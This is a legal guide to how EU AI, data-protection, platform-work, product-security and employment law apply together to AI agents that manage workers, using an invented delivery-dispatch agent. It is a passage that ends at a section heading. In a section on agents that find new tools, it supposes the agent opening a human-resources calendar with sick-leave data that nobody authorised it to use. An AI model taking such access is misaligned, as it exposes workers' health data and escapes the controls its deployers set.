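# AI Agents at Work: Complying with Employment, Platform-Work, Product-Security, Data-Protection and AI Law Together

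## The laws that govern an AI agent at work, and an example agent

An AI agent is an AI system that plans several steps towards a goal and carries them out through other software, with little human approval along the way. Companies use agents to answer customers, screen job applicants, write code and process invoices. Some also use them for algorithmic management, which means using software to assign or monitor work and to evaluate or discipline workers. In the European Union, an agent used this way falls under five bodies of law: the general law on AI, data-protection law, the rules on platform work, the law on the security of digital products, and national employment law. Legislators wrote these laws at different times and for different purposes, and a company has to satisfy all of them with the same product.

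### What counts as an agent

A chatbot answers a question with text and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an AI agent also takes actions. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks, puts them in order, and works through the intermediate steps without a person approving each one. It uses outside software, such as a database, a calendar or an email account, and changes things outside itself by sending a message, rewriting a record or making a payment. It then checks the results and adjusts its plan. The paper treats the use of outside software as the critical difference between an agent and a standalone language model. Agents do all of this to varying degrees, and some ask for confirmation before every action.

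The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on AI, has no legal category for agents. It applies to "AI systems", roughly any machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, including decisions, that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. An agent fits every part of that definition. Nannini and colleagues think the omission is deliberate, because a definition tied to one way of building software would soon have become outdated.

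The term "agentic AI" entered the AI Act in July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended it. The term appears in an annex of codes, in a residual class for emerging technologies. Authorities use the codes to record which kinds of system a notified body (an outside organisation that checks certain products before sale) is competent to assess. A vendor of worker-management software assesses its own product and needs no notified body, so the code changes nothing for the vendor.

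How the law treats an agent therefore depends on its use. According to Nannini and colleagues, the deciding factors are the field in which the agent works, the actions it takes, and whose rights those actions affect. Few legal duties apply to an agent that summarises patents. If the same technology assigns shifts, it becomes a high-risk system, and the AI Act's full set of duties applies. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists tools for managing workers as high-risk, along with exam scoring and credit scoring. When Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, had published no guidance on agents, and its help desk described its thinking on them as "only preliminary".

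### The dispatch agent

The dispatch agent is an invented product that shows how the laws overlap. A delivery company takes orders through an app and fulfils them with 300 employees and 200 self-employed couriers. It buys the agent from a software vendor, which built the agent on another company's language model. The product runs as an app with a cloud service behind it.

The agent assigns shifts and deliveries in a workforce of 500, reads and sends messages, flags lateness, and proposes warnings and account suspensions. Each day it makes about 5,000 assignments, or ten per person if everyone is working, and raises about 60 lateness flags. It proposes four suspensions a week, or roughly 200 a year.

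Suppose a courier writes one evening that her bicycle chain has snapped. The agent looks up her three open deliveries, gives them to two nearby colleagues and cancels her late shift. One of the colleagues, now overloaded, arrives late twice, and the agent records two flags against him that may count towards a warning next month. No manager approved any step. The agent has handled personal data, directed an employee's work, cut a self-employed courier's earnings for the night and added to a record that could lead to someone's dismissal.

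Under the AI Act, the vendor is the provider because it develops the system and markets it under its own name. The delivery company is the deployer because it uses the system in its work. The developer of the language model has separate duties that apply only to the model.

### Five bodies of law

Three of the other four bodies of law are also EU legislation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the handling of personal data. The Platform Work Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) concerns people who work through digital labour platforms. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security duties for products with digital elements, meaning hardware or software that connects to a device or network, along with the remote processing it depends on. National employment law is the fifth. Where a fine is given as a fixed sum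 and a share of worldwide annual turnover, the maximum is normally the higher of the two.

| Body of law | Purpose | Whom it protects | Who enforces it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Trustworthy AI that respects health, safety and fundamental rights | Anyone an AI system may affect | National market surveillance authorities; the AI Office for some systems | €35m or 7% for banned practices; €15m or 3% for breaches of high-risk duties |
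| GDPR | Lawful and fair handling of personal data | Everyone whose data an organisation handles, here employees, couriers and customers | National data-protection authorities | €20m or 4% |
| Platform Work Directive | Better working conditions, correct employment status, fair algorithmic management | People who work through platforms, in part including the self-employed | Data-protection authorities for the data side of algorithmic management; other national authorities and courts for the rest | €20m or 4% for breaches of the algorithmic-management rules on data, explanation and oversight; national penalties for the rest |
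| Cyber Resilience Act | Secure digital products | Businesses and consumers who use them | National market surveillance authorities | €15m or 2.5% |
| National employment law | Fair terms of work, safety, a say for staff | Chiefly employees | Labour inspectorates and courts | Set by each country |

The delivery company counts as a digital labour platform because it offers a service online at customers' request, organises paid work by individuals to provide it, and uses automated monitoring or decision-making systems. All 500 people therefore come under the directive. The employees have all the rights it grants, while the 200 couriers are covered by its rules on personal data and algorithmic management and can contest their status. Where the facts point to direction and control, courts must presume an employment relationship unless the platform disproves it. The European Parliament and Council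 expressly included the use of automated monitoring and decision-making systems among those facts, so tighter control by the dispatch agent weakens the company's case that the couriers are self-employed.

Who supervises the agent under the AI Act depends on who built the model inside it. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office exclusive competence over most systems whose developer, or another firm in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. The vendor here uses an unrelated company's model, so a national authority supervises the agent. If the model's developer sold its own dispatch agent, the AI Office would supervise the developer, but the delivery company, as an outside customer, would still answer to its national authority.

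The fines look similar in the table but differ widely in practice. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Cyber Resilience Act's highest fines apply to breaches of the core security requirements and the manufacturer's main duties; lesser breaches carry lower maximum fines. Mondaq's legal summary, *New EU directive on working through digital labour platforms*, gives the GDPR figures and notes that they also apply to the directive's data rules. With 300 employees, the delivery company is too big to be a small or medium-sized enterprise, but it may be a "small mid-cap", a class that includes companies with up to 750 staff. For that class, the 2026 amendment reversed the usual rule, so the limit for breaches of the high-risk duties is the lower of the two figures rather than the higher. On a turnover of €100 million, the limit would be €3 million under the AI Act, compared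 with €20 million under the GDPR. For some years, the data-protection authority is likely to be the regulator this company has most reason to fear.

### Regulations, directives and national law

A regulation applies directly to companies, with the same text, in all 27 member states. The AI Act, the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act are regulations. A directive requires each member state to write its content into national law by a deadline, and the delivery company then follows that national law. The Platform Work Directive sets minimum protections. A member state may give workers more, but it may not use the directive as a reason to reduce the protection they already have.

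National employment law covers the rest, including contracts, working time, discipline and dismissal. Some of it rests on older EU directives, such as those on safety at work and on informing and consulting staff, which the Platform Work Directive leaves in place. The details vary by country, as do the powers of the works council, a body elected by employees that the employer must inform, consult or, on some matters, reach agreement with. The GDPR also allows member states to add their own rules on employees' data. A vendor that sells the dispatch agent in five countries must therefore comply with one AI Act, while its customers are subject to five systems of labour law.

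### The product-safety model

The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act follow the method that the EU has long used for toys and lifts, which lawyers call the New Legislative Framework. It works in steps:

1. Legislators set essential requirements in general terms, for example that people can oversee the system or that the product resists unauthorised access.
2. European standards bodies write technical standards that spell out how to meet the requirements. Once the Commission officially cites one, it is a harmonised standard, and a maker who follows it enjoys a presumption of compliance.
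3. Before sale, the maker assesses the product, in some categories with a notified body, and compiles technical documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark.
4. After sale, market surveillance authorities check what is on the market.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, authorities in several countries can run simultaneous sweeps of one type of product, and their inspectors may buy it under a cover identity. A missing CE mark or an incomplete technical file is an infringement in itself. If the maker does not fix the problem, the state must restrict the product or take it off the market.

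This method suits a product that is finished when it is released, but an agent's behaviour can change afterwards because its language model is updated or because of what it has stored from earlier tasks. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. The technical standards that might show vendors how to prevent this are late.

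The GDPR, the Platform Work Directive and employment law are based on a relationship that lasts as long as the work does, and most of their duties fall on the delivery company. They apply each time the dispatch agent reads a message or proposes a suspension. A CE mark on the agent would not make any of those suspensions lawful.

### The calendar as of December 2026

Papers and guides from before mid-2026, including the one by Nannini and colleagues, predate the amended AI Act dates. The high-risk duties for employment uses were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU's Official Journal published the amendment on 24 July 2026. The amendment was to take effect three days later, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a notice from the law firm Cuatrecasas.

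| Date | What starts or falls due | Meaning for the dispatch agent |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2018 | GDPR | Applies in full |
| 2 February 2025 | First AI Act bans | No emotion recognition at work |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties for general-purpose models | Concerns the developer of the language model |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other AI Act rules, including transparency | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine |
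| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act reporting | The vendor must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents |
| 2 December 2026 | National laws under the Platform Work Directive | Depends on the country |
| 2 December 2026 | End of the transition period for marking AI-generated content | Concerns systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale | A voluntary template for the vendor |
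| 2 December 2027 | AI Act high-risk duties for listed uses, employment among them | Full duties for vendor and delivery company |
| 11 December 2027 | Remaining Cyber Resilience Act duties | Full security duties for the vendor |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act high-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as lifts | Not relevant to the dispatch agent |

A vendor that sells early gains more than the table shows. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on the market on 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly after that date. The European Parliament and Council explain in the amendment that one unit lawfully sold before then exempts later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar rule for products sold before 11 December 2027, which must meet its requirements only after a substantial modification,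 meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or intended purpose. The act's reporting duty has no such exception and has applied to older products as well since September, when the European Commission announced its start in *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). For an agent, the exemption may not last long, because vendors replace the underlying language model every few months.

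### The dispute over the postponement

Lawmakers justified the delay by saying that standards were late, many states had not set up their authorities, and companies would have had to spend heavily on compliance without knowing what would satisfy a regulator. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the final vote, reports 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. Digital-rights groups and trade unions had opposed the plan since the Commission proposed it in November 2025, arguing that it leaves people exposed to systems already in use.

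Both sides have a point, but the delay is longer than the lawmakers' reasoning justifies. The essential requirements have been fixed since 2024, and the standards bodies were aiming to finish by the end of 2026, a year before the new date. The delay also affects workers unevenly. The delivery company's workers can rely on the GDPR and, in some countries, on a platform-work law. A warehouse employee who gets shifts from a similar agent but does not work for a platform has the GDPR and national employment law, and must wait until December 2027 for the AI Act's rules on oversight and logging.

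### Platform work: four states on time

All but four EU member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to implement the Platform Work Directive, Stawiska (2026) reported for the news site EUobserver in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*. Haász (2026), who relayed the count for the Hungarian site 444, names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had closed their consultations or published work plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. A day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) counted only three states that had implemented it, leaving out Lithuania. The article put the number of people who work through apps in the EU at about 43 million and warned that late states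 risk fines.

On the day itself the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", The Brussels Times reported in *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Unions told Stawiska's outlet that some countries plan to use the occasion to weaken existing labour law, which would be hard to reconcile with the directive's ban on lowering protection.

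Until a state adopts its law, a courier there generally cannot rely on the directive against the delivery company, because the EU's Court of Justice has long held that a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private party. Once the deadline has passed, however, national courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a person who loses out because of the delay may in some cases sue the state. The same agent must therefore now comply with a platform-work law in Italy, but only with the GDPR and older labour law in France, where officials were still drafting the legislation at the start of December. A vendor that sells in both countries would do best to build for the directive's text, since the national laws still to come may add to it but should not fall below it.

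## Listing the agent's actions and the laws each one triggers

All five bodies of law apply to the dispatch agent, but a company with a different agent has to work out which ones it must follow. The internal design of the software gives little help, because most agents share the same one: a language model that calls other software. Nannini and colleagues therefore advise vendors to start with an inventory and classify the agent afterwards. The inventory consists of four lists:

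- the actions the agent can take outside itself, such as sending a message or changing a record
- the data that flow into and out of it
- the systems it connects to
- the people its actions affect, including people who never use it

The vendor then checks each entry against the laws.

### Nine kinds of agent, and a missing one

Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine categories: customer service, recruitment, coding, finance, sales and marketing, research, IT operations, healthcare and personal assistance. Recruitment and healthcare agents are high-risk in their table. Finance agents become high-risk when they assess creditworthiness, IT agents when they help to run critical infrastructure, and customer-service agents when they contribute to decisions on credit or insurance. Most categories involve personal data, so the GDPR applies. Connecting an agent to a payment system also triggers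 payment-services law, and having it post on an online platform triggers the Digital Services Act.

None of the nine categories covers managing existing workers. The paper does mention that the AI Act's high-risk list includes task allocation, performance monitoring and dismissal, but the other laws it maps include no labour or platform-work law. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament's industry committee, also omits them because it covers only digital laws within the committee's remit. An employer who relied on either map would find the AI Act but miss the rules on works councils. For an agent that manages workers, the inventory needs two further checks, against the Platform Work Directive and against national employment law.

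### The AI Act's employment entry

Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If that purpose matches an entry in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, the agent is high-risk unless an exemption applies.

The entry on managing workers, point 4(b), names four uses, and one is enough:

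- making decisions that affect the terms of a work relationship
- making decisions on promotion or on ending the contract
- allocating tasks on the basis of individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics
- monitoring and evaluating people's performance and behaviour

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the most detailed reading of these words. The Commission had to issue its guidelines by 2 February 2026, according to the amended text of the act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but did not publish the draft until 19 May. Stakeholders could comment until 23 June, and adoption had no formal timetable, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's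 Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. SRD still expects national authorities to follow them.

The Commission interprets "decision" broadly, including cases in which a person formally decides but relies significantly on the system's output. The entry therefore still covers the dispatch agent when a manager signs the four suspensions it proposes each week. The entry also covers self-employed people who work through platforms, and a long or frequent suspension of a platform account may have much the same effect as ending the contract. But moving a lunch break within a shift is too minor to count, as long as the worker's total break time stays the same.

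Task allocation can be high-risk when it is based on a person's behaviour or personal characteristics, which the Commission takes to include punctuality, speed of response, acceptance rates and customer ratings. Availability, a forklift permit and distance from the pick-up point are neutral criteria, unless they are proxies for characteristics such as nationality or ethnicity. A system that assigns work by geographical proximity should therefore generally not be high-risk.

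For monitoring, the Commission reads "monitor and evaluate" to mean that either is enough. This is the boldest step in the draft, because the legislators wrote "and", and a vendor could challenge it in court. That argument would not change the result for the dispatch agent, which both records lateness and evaluates people by it.

### The exemption and how profiling removes it

A provider may treat a system on the list as not high-risk if the system has no material influence on decisions. Under Article 6(3), it must meet at least one of four conditions. The system's purpose must be to:

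1. perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders
2. improve the result of work that a person has already finished
3. detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
4. prepare for an assessment that someone else will make

One of the Commission's examples is similar to the dispatch agent. A manufacturer's system collects attendance records that employees entered themselves and sends managers a monthly report. This qualifies as preparatory work because the system doesn't score or flag anyone or make recommendations. The dispatch agent goes further because it flags lateness.

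Under the Commission's approach, vendors cannot avoid high-risk classification by dividing an agent into modules that each have a harmless task. The Commission assesses connected components as one system when together they serve a high-risk purpose, and it names agentic systems as an example. A function can keep its own exemption only if it is separable and its output does not feed the decision. Human involvement, such as an approval step, does not affect whether a use is on the high-risk list, and it matters for the exemption only as evidence that the system's task is procedural or preparatory.

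Even a system that meets one of the four conditions loses the exemption if it profiles people. As in the GDPR, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, reliability, behaviour or location. Using someone's lateness record to judge their reliability is profiling, but sorting people by age is not necessarily profiling. Software that assigns or disciplines workers based on their records nearly always profiles them, so the exemption is of little use for algorithmic management beyond plain record-keeping.

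A provider who relies on the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database before selling it. Authorities can ask for the assessment, overrule it and fine a provider who misclassified a system to avoid the duties. The Commission encourages customers to check the database before they buy. A system that does not match the list does not need this documentation or registration.

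### When the Cyber Resilience Act covers the cloud service

Whether the Cyber Resilience Act applies depends on how the vendor delivers the agent, not on how the agent affects workers. An app that couriers install on their phones is in scope because it is a product with digital elements. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a summary of the Commission's guidance by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a service that people reach only through a web browser is normally out of scope unless it supports the functions of an in-scope product.

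That exception brings in the cloud service behind an app, which the act calls remote data processing. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, covers the two-part test for this. The manufacturer must have developed the remote software or be responsible for its development, and the product must be unable to perform one of its functions without it. The dispatch agent meets both parts. Its planning runs on the vendor's servers, and a courier whose app lost contact with them would receive no deliveries. The vendor's security duties therefore cover the servers as well as the phone. The language model is a harder case because an unrelated company developed it. On the act's wording, it seems to fall outside the remote data processing, but the vendor still has to deal with the risks it brings into the product.

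Whether the Cyber Resilience Act applies depends heavily on how the vendor delivers the software. If the vendor replaced the app with a web page, the same agent could assign the same work to the same people without being covered. Software that a company writes only for its own staff is also outside the act because it never reaches the market, whereas the AI Act covers systems that a company builds for its own use. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced 67 non-binding practical examples on 27 July 2026 to help with such cases.

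Other security laws may still apply to a browser-only agent. NIS2, the EU directive on the cybersecurity of important services, lists postal and courier services, so a delivery company with 300 employees may have its own security duties for the systems it uses.

### What makes a company a digital labour platform

The Platform Work Directive applies to digital labour platforms, and only one of the four conditions that define them concerns software. The company's service must be at least partly online, customers must request it, and organising individuals' paid work must be a necessary and essential part of it. The company must also use automated monitoring or decision-making systems.

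Platform-work law does not cover services whose main purpose is to share or exploit assets, such as short-term rental of flats, or sites where private individuals resell goods.

Because of the fourth condition, a company can become a platform by buying an agent. If the delivery company took orders through its app and a human dispatcher assigned them by telephone, it would meet only the first three conditions. Once the dispatch agent assigns the deliveries, the company meets all four, and its 500 workers gain new rights.

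The directive defines an automated decision-making system as one that takes or supports decisions that significantly affect people who do platform work, such as decisions about their access to assignments, earnings, working time or account suspension. An automated monitoring system supervises or evaluates their work electronically. Neither definition mentions AI or depends on a worker's behaviour or traits. The directive covers even a simple rule that sends each order to the nearest courier, although such a rule may not be an AI system under the AI Act, which requires that the software infer how to produce its output.

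### Personal data and private messages

The GDPR applies when an organisation processes information about an identifiable person. Reading a message counts as processing, so an agent that reads email or chat nearly always triggers the GDPR, whatever its purpose. If a courier writes to the agent that she has broken her wrist, her message contains health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than a delivery address.

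The ePrivacy Directive, the EU's law on confidential communications, adds separate requirements. Nannini and colleagues hold that its confidentiality rule applies whenever an agent reads emails, messages or browser data. That is a safe assumption for planning, but the directive's text is somewhat narrower. It prohibits anyone other than the users from intercepting or monitoring communications over public networks without the users' consent. When a courier writes to the dispatch agent, the company is the intended recipient, so it has intercepted nothing. If the agent reads a chat between two couriers, or between a courier and a customer, the company needs a much stronger justification. The directive also restricts access to information stored on a person's phone, which affects the app's location tracking.

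### The dispatch agent, action by action

For the inventory, we assume that the dispatch agent chooses who gets a delivery by weighing distance, current workload and each person's punctuality. The table leaves out the Cyber Resilience Act, which applies to the app and its cloud service as a whole. The last column mainly concerns the 300 employees.

| What the agent does | AI Act | GDPR and confidentiality rules | Platform Work Directive | National employment law |
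|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigns deliveries | High-risk: allocates tasks by behaviour | Personal data, with profiling | Automated decisions on access to work | Limits on the employer's instructions |
| Assigns and cancels shifts | High-risk: affects working time and pay | Personal data | Automated decisions on working time and earnings | Working-time and notice rules |
| Tracks location through the app | High-risk if used to evaluate people | Personal data; rules on access to phones | Automated monitoring | Works council rights in many countries |
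| Reads messages | Depends on what it does with them | Personal data, sometimes on health; confidentiality if others are talking | Ban on processing private conversations | Privacy at work |
| Sends messages to staff and customers | Transparency | Personal data | No separate trigger | Rules on formal notices |
| Flags lateness | High-risk: monitors and evaluates | Profiling | Automated monitoring | Disciplinary rules |
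| Proposes warnings | High-risk: affects the work relationship | Personal data, with profiling | Supports decisions on working conditions | Disciplinary procedure |
| Proposes account suspensions | High-risk: may amount to ending the contract | Rules on automated decisions | Supports decisions on accounts | Protection against dismissal |

The AI Act classifies the system as a whole, so a single high-risk action subjects every function to the full duties, including routine messages to customers. To avoid this for customer messages, a vendor would have to sell them as a separate product that feeds nothing into the assignments. Under the GDPR and the Platform Work Directive, the company has to justify each use of the data, so reading private chats unlawfully remains a violation even if the resulting shift plan is lawful.

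The table also shows which data the company could do without. If the agent stopped using punctuality to assign deliveries, the first row would no longer be high-risk, but the lateness flags and suspensions would keep the agent on the list.

### Two variants

Suppose the vendor also sells a simpler version that offers each delivery to the nearest available courier. It does not record lateness, propose warnings or change shifts. A third agent runs the delivery company's IT helpdesk. Employees describe a problem in a browser window, and the agent resets passwords, grants access to files and installs software.

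| Law | Dispatch agent | Distance-only agent | IT helpdesk agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | High-risk | Generally not high-risk | Not high-risk |
| GDPR | Applies, with profiling | Applies, chiefly to location data | Applies |
| Confidentiality rules | Apply to other people's chats and to phones | Apply to phones | Apply if it opens mailboxes |
| Platform Work Directive | Applies | Applies | Usually not triggered |
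| Cyber Resilience Act | Applies to app and cloud service | Applies to app and cloud service | Outside while it runs only in a browser |
| National employment law | Affects most functions | Often a duty to inform or consult staff | Sometimes a duty to inform or consult staff |

The distance-only agent avoids the heaviest set of AI Act duties but few others. Its couriers keep the directive's rights, because the agent still decides who gets work. If a single update made the agent offer fewer jobs to couriers who often decline them, it would become high-risk, because the Commission gives almost exactly this case as an example of allocation by behaviour. If the tool instead only recommended busy areas, the Commission would regard it as outside the entry, provided couriers could ignore it without penalty and the company kept no record of who did.

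Small changes can also bring the helpdesk agent under other laws. If it needs a program on each laptop to install software, and its vendor sells that program, the Cyber Resilience Act applies to the program and the cloud service behind it. If the agent locks couriers out of their accounts, it supports decisions that the Platform Work Directive covers. The AI Act applies if a manager asks for a monthly list of the employees who make the most mistakes. Telling only the employee concerned about the mistakes would not trigger the Act, because the Commission excludes tools that support workers and report nothing to the employer. The Commission also excludes systems that serve purely to protect company assets, which may cover an agent that looks for hijacked accounts.

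### Agents for any purpose

An inventory is easiest to draw up for a product with a known job. Many vendors sell agents that can do almost any office task, and they do not know whether a customer will use one to plan a conference or to rank staff for redundancy. Nannini and colleagues suggest that such vendors either restrict the agent's purpose, both by contract and in the software, for example by excluding employment, credit and healthcare, or design for the strictest set of duties that a foreseeable use would trigger.

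Under the Commission's draft, if a vendor presents its agent as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service does not help a vendor whose advertising shows the agent drawing up rotas.

This reading is open to challenge. The AI Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside that purpose. The Commission repeats the distinction but also uses foreseeability to help determine the intended purpose. A vendor could argue that the legislators left foreseeable misuse to the risk assessment of systems that are already high-risk. But a narrow reading would let a vendor advertise an agent for every use without taking responsibility for any of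 them. For now, a vendor that does not want the high-risk duties should exclude high-risk uses in every document and block the obvious ones in the product. A customer that uses the agent for shifts anyway may itself take on the provider's duties.

### Agents that find new tools

Some agents can find and connect to new software while they work, so an inventory of their actions made on the day of release can be out of date within hours. The dispatch agent, looking for a way to predict absences, might discover that it can open the human-resources calendar, which records sick leave. Although nobody planned that action, it would add health data, a new evaluation of employees and probably a new subject for the works council.

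Nannini and colleagues distinguish between an agent choosing from a documented catalogue of tools and an agent using tools in ways nobody foresaw. The vendor can test and document choices from the catalogue before release, but an unforeseen use may be a change that the original assessment does not cover.

They also describe how the inventory could work while the agent runs. The vendor arranges possible actions in four levels, from the field of work through the business process and the type of decision to the single action. Each proposed action takes on the legal labels and risks of the levels above it, and live information, such as the model's confidence, helps determine how much human oversight the action needs. For example, when the dispatch agent tries to cancel a shift, the software would classify this as a decision on working time and apply the rules for such decisions.

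The scheme works only for actions that somebody has placed in the hierarchy. The simplest rule for any other action is to block it until a person has classified it, so that the agent can take only the actions in the inventory. This removes some of the flexibility that companies buy agents for, but an agent that manages workers has little need to discover tools on its own, so its vendor should accept the loss.

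### Powerful agents outside the high-risk list

An agent can do great damage in a use that Annex III does not list. The IT helpdesk agent may have administrator rights over every account in the company, so a mistake could lock out 500 people or expose the whole payroll. A coding agent can release faulty software to thousands of customers. The AI Act's general bans, such as the one on harmful manipulation, still apply to both agents, as do its transparency duties towards the people they deal with. But the act does not require their providers to build in human oversight, keep logs or test for robustness.

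According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft cybersecurity standard for the AI Act identifies open-ended code execution as a risk. The standard also illustrates limited access with an email agent that needs permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. Its duties apply to high-risk systems, but most coding and email agents are not high-risk, so their vendors don't have to follow it.

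When the Commission considers adding uses to Annex III, it must take into account how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override it. But it may add only uses within the eight existing areas, which do not include general IT administration, so closing the gap for the helpdesk agent would probably take new legislation.

Other laws cover part of the gap. The GDPR requires appropriate security for personal data, which should rule out giving an agent unlimited rights without good reason. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to agents that vendors deliver as installed software. Neither helps much when a browser-based agent destroys data that are not personal, such as a company's designs or accounts, so the customer has to rely on its contract with the vendor.

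### The 2026 change for AI in machinery

AI also counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The 2026 amendment changed this rule in two ways.

The amendment first narrowed the term "safety component". The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the old definition risked extending the high-risk class too far. The term no longer covers AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance, though it still covers AI whose failure would endanger health and safety.

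The other change moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's annex of product laws. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, legislators did this because applying both laws together might create overlaps. The AI Act's classification rule still applies to Section B products, but its duties on risk management, logging and human oversight do not apply directly. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational safety in Europe, says in its notice *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the regulation becomes the main framework for AI with a safety function in a machine. The Commission has until August 2028 to add the AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

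Trade unions object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, which Ståhl and Romani (2026) wrote for the European Trade Union Confederation. They describe a hypothetical forklift whose AI should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind a stack of boxes. The driver brakes in time, but nobody can find out afterwards whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault, because the forklift kept no record. Ståhl and Romani argue that manufacturers may use the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but that a standard cannot create a protection missing from the law.

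Their concern about content is stronger than their concern about timing. The AI Act's duties for AI in regulated products have been postponed to 2 August 2028 anyway, so forklift drivers lose little unless the Commission misses its deadline or leaves out the duty to keep records. In either case they lose a good deal, because the AI Act no longer provides a fallback.

The change does not affect the dispatch agent, because the agent is not part of a machine and the employment entry in Annex III is a separate route to high-risk classification. A depot could still fall under both laws. If the delivery company bought self-driving carts and let the agent plan the work around them, the Machinery Regulation would govern the carts' collision sensors, and the AI Act would govern the agent that decided who worked beside the carts and for how many hours.

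## Settling who is responsible under each law

These laws assign each duty to a defined role, so a company has to know its roles before it can list its duties. The roles differ from one law to the next. The vendor of the dispatch agent has most of the duties under the AI Act, far fewer under the GDPR, and none towards the couriers under employment law.

### The roles in each law

Nannini and colleagues note that one company can be both provider and deployer under the AI Act, for example when it builds an agent for its own staff. Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* reproduces the definitions of two roles for firms that pass a system on. An importer is a firm in the EU that places on the market a system bearing the name of a company from outside the EU. A distributor is any other firm in the supply chain that makes the system available. If an American vendor sold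 through a reseller in Dublin, the reseller would be the importer. The vendor would still be the provider, because the amended act, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers wherever they are based.

Under the GDPR, a company's role is determined separately for each use of personal data, so it can be a controller for one use and a processor for another. The vendor is normally a processor, even though it designed the dispatch agent. European data-protection authorities let a processor choose technical details, such as the type of database, as long as the controller decides the essentials: the purpose, whose data and which data are used, how long they are kept and who sees them. The delivery company is normally the controller because it decides these things when it chooses to use the agent to dispatch its couriers, even if it accepts the vendor's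 default settings.

The Cyber Resilience Act places most duties on the manufacturer, which develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A customer that only uses the product has no duties under the act.

In employment law, the employer is the party to the employment contract, but courts in most countries look at who actually gives the instructions rather than at the contract's wording. The Platform Work Directive adds the digital labour platform, which organises the work, and the intermediary, which stands between the platform and the person who does it, either through contracts with both or as a link in a chain of subcontractors. According to Alvarado's *EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), the directive protects people doing platform work in the EU wherever the platform has its seat.

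### The roles around the dispatch agent

Suppose the delivery company takes on 40 extra couriers for the Christmas season through a subcontractor, which employs them. The agent assigns their deliveries like everyone else's. A depot manager, one of the company's 300 employees, gives the agent its instructions.

| Party | AI Act | GDPR | Platform Work Directive | Cyber Resilience Act | National employment law |
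|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Provider of a general-purpose model; supplier to the vendor | Usually a sub-processor (a processor working for another processor) if messages reach its servers | None | Usually none for the agent | None |
| Vendor | Provider | Processor | None | Manufacturer | None |
| Delivery company | Deployer | Controller | Digital labour platform | None while it only uses the product | Employer of the 300; for the 200 self-employed, the facts decide |
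| Subcontractor | Second deployer if its own supervisors use the agent | Controller for its staff records; sometimes joint controller | Intermediary | None | Employer of the 40 |
| Depot manager | None while working under the company's authority | None while following the company's instructions | None; acts for the platform | None | Employee who acts for the employer |

The subcontractor's row is the least settled. If the two firms decide together how many late arrivals lead to a warning, they are joint controllers. They must agree which of them informs the couriers and answers their requests, although a courier may approach either firm. The delivery company also cannot avoid the directive by hiring through a subcontractor. Member states must ensure that people who work through an intermediary have the same level of protection as those who contract with the platform directly, by making both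 firms liable where appropriate.

### Autonomy does not shift responsibility

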